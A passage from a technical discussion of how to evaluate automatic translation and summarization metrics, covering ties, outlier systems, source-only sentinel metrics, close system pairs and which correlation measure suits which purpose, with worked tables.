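Breaking ties, for instance, does not always improve a metric. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) copied two metrics that often give tied scores, GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, and added random noise to every score in the copies. The noise was too small to reverse the order of any two different scores, so it added no information. They then varied the share of tied human scores in Chinese–English data from WMT23 and computed tie-calibrated accuracy. When human ties were rare, the noisy copies clearly beat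 the originals. With no human ties, the copy of GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second among the metrics compared and the original second to last, because a tied metric score is then always wrong, while a random guess is right half the time.

### Outlier systems

WMT dropped Pearson's *r* because a single very bad system can inflate it, and the same weakness can put a poor metric ahead of a good one. Suppose people give five systems average scores of 70, 71, 72, 73 and 30, and two metrics score the same systems:

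| | Scores | Pearson, all five | Pearson, first four | Kendall, all five | Kendall, first four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 0.72, 0.71, 0.73, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.995 | −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.33 |
| Metric B | 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73, 0.69 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose four systems are good and a fifth is much worse. Metric A misorders most of the good systems but scores the fifth almost perfectly, while metric B orders every pair correctly but understates how bad the fifth is. Because the fifth system dominates Pearson's *r*, a significance test on *r* would, with enough inputs, find A significantly better than B, even though B is the better metric for choosing among the four good systems.

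Kendall's tau is less sensitive to the outlier, but is still affected by it. Metric A's tau rises from −0.33 to 0.20 because the fifth system adds four easy pairs to the original six. One outlier among *N* systems appears in 2/*N* of the pairs, which is 40% here but only 14% with 14 systems.

In the translation data from WMT 2019, *Tangled up in BLEU* found outliers in 12 of 18 language pairs. The effect of removing them on system-level Pearson correlations varied widely:

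| Languages | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English–Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati–English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-2 compares a translation with its source, without a human reference. Its high correlation with human judgments for English–German came entirely from two bad systems out of 22, and it was useless for ranking the other 20.

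The share of significant metric pairs may not reveal this problem. Removing the two outliers widens the gap between BLEU and ESIM from 0.02 to 0.12, but by the usual formula BLEU's standard error also grows, from about 0.013 to 0.079. The gap is roughly one and a half standard errors either way. (The calculation is crude, because the formula assumes normally distributed scores and ignores the similarity between the two metrics.)

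To find outliers, the paper measures how far each system's human score $s_i$ lies from the median:

$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \mathrm{median}(s)}{1.483 \times \mathrm{median}\,|s - \mathrm{median}(s)|}$$

It removes systems with a $z_i$ more than 2.5 from zero in either direction. In the five-system example, the median is 71 and the median distance from it is 1, so the bad system has a $z_i$ of −27.6 and the others stay within 1.35 of zero. The same cutoff on ordinary standardised scores would not remove the bad system, because its score inflates the standard deviation. With only five systems, no ordinary standardised score can be more than 1.79 from zero.

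The outlier rule uses only human scores, so it does not remove a system merely because a metric scored it wrongly. Removing outliers can still hide a metric's mistakes. For Gujarati–English, most metrics scored a weak system too high, and BLEU's correlation rises when that system is left out. Reporting the correlation with and without outliers avoids choosing between the two distortions.

Soft pairwise accuracy limits the influence of outliers. The saving ratio should also be fairly resistant to them, because it computes a separate correlation for each pair of systems, so an outlier can affect only the pairs that include it.

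### Metrics that cannot see the translation

Perrella and colleagues exposed a different weakness in global Pearson using three sentinel metrics, which DiIanni and Deutsch later reused. Each sentinel is a neural network trained on human scores from WMT 2017 to 2022, but it has only one input: the source, the human reference or the translation. The source-only and reference-only sentinels therefore give every translation of a sentence the same score.

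The table shows Pearson correlations with human scores for Chinese–English at WMT23:

| Metric | Global | Item level | Input level |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 | 0.610 | 0.421 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.580 | 0.578 | 0.201 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.540 | 0.561 | 0.000 |
| Reference-only sentinel | 0.506 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 | 0.378 | 0.434 |
| COMET | 0.396 | 0.345 | 0.364 |
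| BLEU | 0.119 | 0.093 | 0.208 |

Under both global and item-level grouping, only four of the 32 ordinary entries scored higher than the source-only sentinel, which predicts which sentences are hard to translate. If sentences with many names tend to produce more errors, for example, a metric can raise its global correlation by giving lower scores to every translation that contains many names, including perfect ones. This doesn't help when comparing translations of the same input, because they all contain roughly the same names.

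The problem was less severe for Hebrew–English, where the source-only sentinel had a global correlation of 0.334, below COMET's 0.401. Replacing Pearson with Kendall did not remove the problem, since the sentinels again ranked lower with input-level grouping than with global grouping.

These results weaken the case for choosing global Pearson because of its discriminative power. On the Chinese–English data, global Pearson sorted the metrics into 24 significance clusters and input-level Pearson sorted them into 14. But global Pearson ranked the source-only sentinel, which never reads the translation, in the fourth cluster and COMET, a standard metric, in the ninth. The clusters also come from a test that swaps outputs one at a time, which probably exaggerates how well global Pearson separates metrics.

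Real metrics may rely on the same cues. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated more strongly with those of the source-only sentinel (0.750) than with human scores (0.650). Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because both are neural networks trained on much of the same data. XCOMET-Ensemble also almost never scored translations longer than 400 characters above 0.9, although people rated many of them perfect or nearly so. Controlling for the source-only sentinel with the standard partial correlation formula lowers XCOMET-Ensemble's correlation with human scores from 0.65 to about 0.44, close to its input-level correlation of 0.42. XCOMET-Ensemble therefore does measure translation quality, but its global correlation overstates how well it does so.

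There are arguments for keeping global grouping. According to Perrella and colleagues, the WMT organisers chose it in 2021 because the other groupings give only a partial view. Perrella and colleagues also concede that input-level grouping computes each correlation from few translations and cannot test whether a metric distinguishes good translations from bad ones in absolute terms. A company that sends every translation below a fixed score to a human editor needs that absolute judgment. Even for this purpose, a metric should be compared with the source-only sentinel rather than with zero, because a global correlation of 0.54 is unimpressive if it can be reached without using the translation.

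PDP, the correlation of score differences within each input, partly answers the objection because it ignores input difficulty. DiIanni and Deutsch added a random amount to each segment's scores, using the same amount for all translations of a segment but different amounts for different segments. Only one of four measures, global Pearson, changed. However, an editor cannot use PDP to tell whether a translation is good enough in absolute terms.

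Gao, Hu and colleagues, whose twelve-measure comparison favoured global Pearson, mention the sentinel results as related work but did not include sentinels among their 32 metrics. (They also describe the second affected grouping as system-level. Perrella and colleagues call it "System Grouping", but it is the item level.)

### Pairs of similar systems

A measure can also owe its precision to the wrong pairs of systems. Researchers mostly compare close competitors, and in the 2022 study by Deutsch and colleagues, ROUGE-1's agreement with people almost vanished for systems within half a point of each other, a typical published gain:

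| Dataset | ROUGE-1's tau, all pairs | ROUGE-1's tau, pairs within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | 0.73 | 0 |

SummEval has roughly 24 close pairs, so a tau of 0.08 corresponds to about 13 pairs in the right order and 11 in the wrong order. A half-point gain in ROUGE-1 is therefore almost no evidence of which system people would prefer.

The exact figures are uncertain. If ROUGE ordered 24 independent pairs at random, tau would typically be about 0.2 above or below zero, so the true value could well be 0.3. Noise in the human scores also matters more when systems are close. *Tangled up in BLEU* gives an extreme example from German–English translation, where BLEU's correlation with human scores was perfect over the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 over the top four. Replacing one of the four systems reversed the result, which is better evidence of noise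 than of a change in BLEU's quality.

Translation data support the general point with many more comparisons: 1,362 pairs of systems across all the language pairs at WMT 2019. When BLEU showed a significant difference of up to 3 points, human judgments showed no significant difference more than half the time. This fell to about a quarter of the time when the BLEU difference was between 3 and 5 points. Human judgments also showed a significant difference for half of the pairs that BLEU could not separate.

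A highly discriminative measure may get most of its precision from pairs of systems that are already easy to tell apart. In Pearson's *r*, which is a correlation of pairwise differences, each pair contributes the product of its gap under the metric and its gap in the human scores. If the two gaps grow in proportion, a pair of systems 5 points apart counts 100 times as much as a pair half a point apart. Two metrics can therefore differ significantly under Pearson because one spaces the easy pairs more accurately, even if both metrics are equally bad at ordering close competitors.

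Calculating the correlation only on pairs of systems with close scores makes it more relevant but less discriminative. With 24 pairs and no ties, tau can take only 25 values, so many metrics cannot be separated. Deutsch and colleagues recommend reporting correlations for several ranges of score gaps, and asking people to compare similar systems directly instead of rating systems of widely varying quality. The second recommendation costs more, but only it adds information about the systems that are hard to tell apart.

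### New systems

Soft pairwise accuracy and the saving ratio do better on counts of significant metric pairs, but those counts come from a test that swaps all of an input's scores together and keeps the systems fixed. Thompson and colleagues warn that such tests use a single test set and may not reflect how metrics perform in another domain. Because the test keeps the systems fixed, the counts are also weak evidence about which metric would do better on new systems, though this is an inference and not a finding of either paper.

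Suppose two metrics are equally good over systems in general. On any particular set of 14 systems, one will correlate better with people by luck. Say this luck gives the gap between their correlations a standard deviation of 0.05, and noise from the inputs adds another 0.05. A test that accounts only for the inputs, at the 5% level, then behaves as follows under a normal approximation:

| Number of inputs | Noise from inputs | Chance of a significant difference |
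|---|---|---|
| As in the experiment | 0.05 | 17% |
| 4 times as many | 0.025 | 38% |
| 16 times as many | 0.0125 | 63% |

The test is working correctly, since the two metrics really do differ on those 14 systems and more inputs make the difference clearer. But adding inputs raises the measure's discriminative power without making its ranking of the metrics more reliable for a fifteenth system. Deutsch and colleagues' work on summarization suggests that this matters in practice, because confidence intervals that accounted only for the choice of inputs were much too narrow.

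A researcher can check for this with little extra work by leaving out some systems and ranking the metrics again. Thompson and colleagues did this and found soft pairwise accuracy more stable than pairwise accuracy. That stability is better evidence for using it than the larger number of significant pairs. Gao, Sicilia and Shi kept the systems fixed when they tested the stability of the saving ratio. Perrella and colleagues call for tests of how stable metric rankings are with different numbers of systems, because each input-level correlation is computed from so few translations.

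### Matching the measure to the purpose

The saving ratio separated the most metrics of any system-level measure that Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested, but it is also the clearest example of a measure that should not replace the others, because it squares each correlation and so discards the sign. A metric that reversed every human score would rank all the systems backwards and still get a perfect ratio of 1.

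This makes sense when the metric is used to reduce the number of human ratings needed. In the earlier example, a metric with a weight of 0.5 corrected system A's lead from 2.0 to 1.7. Reversing the metric's scores would change the weight to −0.5, and the corrected lead would still be 1.7, because the human ratings show which direction is right. Without those ratings, the reversed metric would rank the worse system higher.

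Gao, Sicilia and Shi say that the ratio does not measure agreement with people. They add that its higher discriminative power and stability do not mean it can replace other meta-metrics, which have different meanings and uses.

Discriminative power is a good reason to choose between two measures of the same thing. Soft pairwise accuracy and pairwise accuracy both measure agreement about which system is better, so the more discriminative one is usually preferable. But discriminative power is a poor reason to choose the saving ratio over soft pairwise accuracy, or global Pearson over PDP, because the two measures in each pair capture different things.

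| Purpose | Suitable measure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two systems | Soft pairwise accuracy, with results for close pairs reported separately | How many close pairs there are, and whether people can order them |
| Comparing outputs for the same input | PDP or input-level Pearson | Extreme scores for PDP, and the number of systems for input-level Pearson |
| Applying one quality threshold to all outputs | Global Pearson | How far the metric beats a source-only sentinel |
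| Saving human annotation | Saving ratio | That people will still rate some outputs from both systems |
| Ranking many metrics | The measure that fits the metrics' intended use, with discriminative power as a tie-breaker | Whether the ranking holds when some systems, especially outliers, are left out |
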